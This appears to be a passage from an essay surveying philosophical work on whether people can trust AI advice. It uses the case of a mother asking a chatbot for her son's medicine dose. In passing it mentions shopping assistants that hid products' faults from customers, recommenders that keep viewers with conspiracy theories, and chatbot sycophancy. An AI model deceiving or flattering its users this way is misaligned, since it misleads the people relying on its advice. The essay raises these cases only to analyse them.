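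The feel of the exchange doesn't seem to help either. A warmer voice doesn't make a dose any more likely to be correct, and Iizuka worries that people who unconsciously take a chatbot for a person will look for the wrong warning signs. Still, unlike the thermometer comparison, the category reflects the fact that the mother has received a claim in words, although no person made it. Freiman traces responsibility for the claim to the people and institutions behind the machine, but leaves open how to divide it among them.

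### Is a reliability score enough?

Governments and companies often say they want trustworthy AI. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) think the goal should be reliable AI instead. On their account, trusting someone morally means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. Machines neither understand moral norms nor feel moved to follow them, so trusting them in this way is a mistake, and calling them trustworthy encourages it.

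They also argue that moral trustworthiness wouldn't help. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which American child-welfare staff use when somebody reports that a child may be at risk. The tool scores each case by how likely the welfare services are to become involved in the long run. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score; otherwise a screener decides, and she may have information that the tool lacks, for instance that two parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other.

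The screener needs to follow the score only when it is right. Giving the tool a conscience would not help her tell when that is. If the tool reported that fear had guided its score, she would have to find out why. Dorsch and Deroy would rather give her a second figure showing how reliable the score is and an explanation of what would change it, such as the absence of a parent's recent drugs charge.

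They accept that moral trust is useful when nobody knows how reliable someone is. If your partner has never cut hair, you have no record to judge him by, but you might let him cut yours because he is considerate and will take care. They think we need not lack such a record for a system that engineers have trained on cases with known answers.

This is a good argument about tools with one job, although one of the figures they recommend is the wrong kind. They treat the F1 score as a measure of how confident a system is in a particular classification. In fact it summarises performance on a whole set of cases:

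F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the system flags. Suppose 100 children are at risk. One tool flags 50 of them and wrongly flags six other families. Another flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 other families. Both have an F1 score of 0.64, although the first misses half the children and half of the second's flags are wrong. A screener can't learn anything from either score about the case in front of her. Dorsch and Deroy also mention probabilities for individual cases, which would be much more useful to her if they were well calibrated and separated real cases from others well.

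Someone also has to choose which score to show and decide whether the test cases are recent enough and similar enough to the new ones. The screener can't check these judgments from the score, so she has to take someone's word for them.

Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained for tasks with known right answers, which excludes chatbots, and they regard using AI in new situations without the required training as bad engineering. But people already ask chatbots about all kinds of things. A chatbot's score on a medical exam gives the mother only a rough idea of how likely this dose is to be right, so she is in much the same position as the person about to have the haircut.

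The mother may not need moral trust, because the partner's good character helps mainly by making him go slowly, ask before he cuts and stop if it is going badly. A chatbot without any moral feelings could similarly ask whether the boy has already had any medicine today, and decline to answer if it didn't recognise the product. Dorsch and Deroy may therefore be right that nobody needs a machine with a conscience, but the mother needs the chatbot to take precautions like these as well as to have a good reliability score.

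### Trustworthy at what?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that a machine can be trustworthy without a conscience. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and derive a machine's obligations from its functions. A heart ought to pump blood, and one that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning, though it has no motives. Artefacts have design functions, which come from their makers' intentions, and many also have etiological functions, which come from their history. People go on making knives because earlier knives cut well, so a knife ought to cut, even if its designer deliberately made it blunt.

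A cancer-diagnosis program designed to miss the most common tumours would work as its designers intended. It would still fail an obligation that comes with being a cancer-diagnosis program, because hospitals keep using such programs for their ability to find tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the function a program gets from this history of use takes precedence over the function its designers intended when the two conflict.

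On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines how much is enough. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time might be trustworthy enough for a pub quiz but not for advice on children's medicines. The account also avoids a difficulty for Hawley's view that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. That view would wrongly count a self-driving car that refused every destination as trustworthy, because the car would break no commitments.

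In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer critics of their account of trustworthiness. J. Adam Carter had posed a dilemma. If only the function of representing the world accurately can make a machine trustworthy, the account can't handle a program like AlphaCode, whose function is to write useful code. If every function counts, YouTube's recommender system may come out as perfectly trustworthy, because it might excel at its function of keeping people watching by feeding them conspiracy theories. Rune Nyrup raised the same worry about systems that fulfil their function against their users' interests.

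Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender may be trustworthy, but only at keeping people watching, since preventing conspiracy theories was never its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, whose boss can rely on him to kill promptly when ordered. In their view, moral norms determine whether and how we should use such a system, but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to someone deciding whom to believe. The gang member is trustworthy from his boss's point of view, but that doesn't help the victim. A user who hears that a chatbot is trustworthy has to ask what it is trustworthy at and who benefits. If people keep using chatbots because the answers are true, then giving true answers is part of their function. But if people keep using them because the answers are pleasant, then the shopping assistants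 that hid a product's faults from satisfied customers performed their function well.

Nyrup would instead derive a machine's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines have also taken over human roles, and that it is implausible to hold those machines to moral norms. That seems right about factories but less convincing about chatbots. The job of stamping out car doors carried no duty of honesty, so the press that replaced the worker didn't need one. People who give advice do have duties of honesty, which exist to protect the listener. It therefore seems reasonable to judge a machine that gives advice by how well it protects the listener too.

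On either view, this kind of obligation isn't owed to anyone in particular. Kelp and Simion suggest that a machine might betray us, since its functions entitle us to expect certain things of it. But a knife's function also entitles a cook to expect it to cut, and a blunt knife doesn't betray the cook. The account explains why a chatbot that gives wrong doses is a bad chatbot, but not what anyone owes the boy's mother.

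### Credibility and good conduct

In a November 2025 talk, *Credible LLMs*, Löschke proposed assessing models for credibility. He argued that reliability isn't enough for an adviser because advice is supposed to give you a reason, whereas relying on a train just means building its arrival into your plans. But he thought trustworthiness is too much to require, because a trustworthy adviser considers everything that affects your good. A friend might tell you to turn down a well-paid job because she knows you would miss your family. A credible tax adviser only has to know the tax rules and tell you truthfully what you would take home.

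Löschke turns truthfulness into rules of behaviour for a language model. The model shouldn't nudge people towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise it lacks, and it should point out gaps in its information. These rules are much easier to test than goodwill, and tests of sycophancy already cover part of the second. The first needs some care, because a good adviser would still tell the mother, "Ask a pharmacist before you give him a second dose," even though this pushes her towards a course of action.

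Philosophers disagree about whether an expert's word should replace your own reasons on a matter or be added to them. Whatever is right for human experts, Löschke also recommends that people add a credible model's advice to their own reasons, so that they stay in control of their decisions.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, mostly at DeepMind, ask for something similar but more demanding. Their paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, is about AI agents that gather and produce knowledge with little supervision. Such an agent should be competent, which includes separating established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping up with events. If it learns that there is a new pope, for example, it should also revise its beliefs about the Church's positions. It should behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful,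 admitting the limits of its knowledge and changing its mind when the evidence changes. They think it can do this regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

Marchal and colleagues also want a model's claims to be falsifiable, meaning presented in a way that lets others prove them wrong. The model should be able to show what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. They recognise that a model's account of its own reasoning may be unreliable, but a statement of conditions can still be useful. If the chatbot adds that its figure is only for the weaker of two syrups, the mother can check the bottle.

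Marchal and colleagues don't expect good conduct by the model to be enough. People believe human experts partly because of the institutions around them, such as peer review and penalties for dishonesty. For AI, they would have the public help decide what level of error is unacceptable in medicine or law, and would give agents secure credentials that identify their developer and version. With these credentials, the mother could at least find out which company's product had misled her. Their examples of redress are public records of major updates and the retraction of false outputs, which would help future parents more than her.

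### Words with no one behind them

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on an online forum, argues that even a perfectly accurate model's text would lack what people mainly care about when they exchange words, which is the thinking that produced them. The essay claims that, as of 2025, there was no such thinking behind a language model's text, so the text can't do what ordinary writing does in communication. It concludes that people shouldn't share or read a model's text as if someone had written it.

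The claim about what lies behind the text is disputable, given the evidence that models represent some of the facts they write about. Even if it is correct, how much is lost depends on the text. If a chatbot finds two factors of an enormous number, anyone can check them by multiplying, so it doesn't matter who or what found them. But a restaurant review that reads "I was ill all night after the mussels" is worthless unless someone ate the mussels and was ill.

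The boy's dose falls in between. Other people can check it, so the answer can be useful even if it doesn't come from personal experience. But his mother can't easily check it, and if a person had told her, she could have asked how they knew.

The advice about sharing seems right even for people who think chatbots are very reliable. Suppose the mother's sister, who is a nurse, pastes a chatbot's answer into a message without saying where it came from. The mother will believe it as a nurse's answer, though no nurse has considered the question. If the sister checks the answer first and sends it as her own, it becomes her proxy assertion.

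Careful writing also used to be some evidence that a person had put effort into it. A council that received a long, detailed objection to a new road could assume that somebody cared enough to spend an evening writing it. When a chatbot can produce the same letter in a minute, the council has less reason to assume this, even about residents who did spend the evening. Those residents are worse off no matter how accurate the chatbot's letters are.

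### A dose from a model that is wrong once in 50

Suppose that the chatbot is wrong on 2% of questions like the mother's, that she knows this from a well-conducted test, and that nobody has agreed to answer for what it says. On Sosa's account, she can justifiably believe the dose it gives if 98% counts as reliable. Pritchard would deny that she knows the dose if the chatbot's answer could easily have been wrong. But in deciding how much medicine to give, she also has to consider how large a mistake is likely to be. A 2% chance of error is acceptable if the dose would only be slightly weak, but far too high if it could be ten times too large and she could ring a pharmacist instead.

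An average error rate of 2% may also hide a much higher rate for some group of questions, as with the children's doses in the hospital pharmacy's test. Dorsch and Deroy's proposal would help her, as long as the score was for this answer and not for the model as a whole.

Her own sense of whether the figure looks right won't help much. The table applies Iizuka's formula to a model that is right 98% of the time. The second row is for a reader who judges answers about as well as the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, and the third is for a hypothetical expert who judges nine in ten correctly.

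| Reader | Errors among the answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 2% | none |
| Judges 59% of answers correctly | 1.4% | 41% |
| Judges 90% of answers correctly | 0.2% | 10% |

A pharmacist could use this model quite safely. The mother would do better to compare it with another source, as Löschke recommends. Suppose she reads the leaflet in the box, misreads such leaflets once in 100 times, and makes her mistakes independently of the chatbot's. If the two figures agree, the chance that both are wrong is at most about one in 5,000. If they differ, her reading of the leaflet is right about two times out of three, so she would probably give the wrong dose if she relied on the chatbot instead.

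Nobody answers for the chatbot, whereas pharmacists on a telephone helpline would be answerable for what they told her. But if the pharmacists were also wrong 2% of the time, the figure they gave her would be no more likely to be right than the chatbot's. So reliability can be enough for believing this one answer.

The difference shows up after a mistake. A pharmacist who notices her error can ring back before the next dose, and the boy's family can make a claim against the service. If 100,000 parents ask the chatbot, about 2,000 will get a wrong dose. If the company had to compensate them, it would have a strong reason to find out what the wrong answers had in common. Otherwise it might never look, and the error rate could rise after an update without any parent hearing of it. The medicine's manufacturer, by contrast, has to answer for the leaflet, so the family at least knows whom to complain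 to if the leaflet is wrong.
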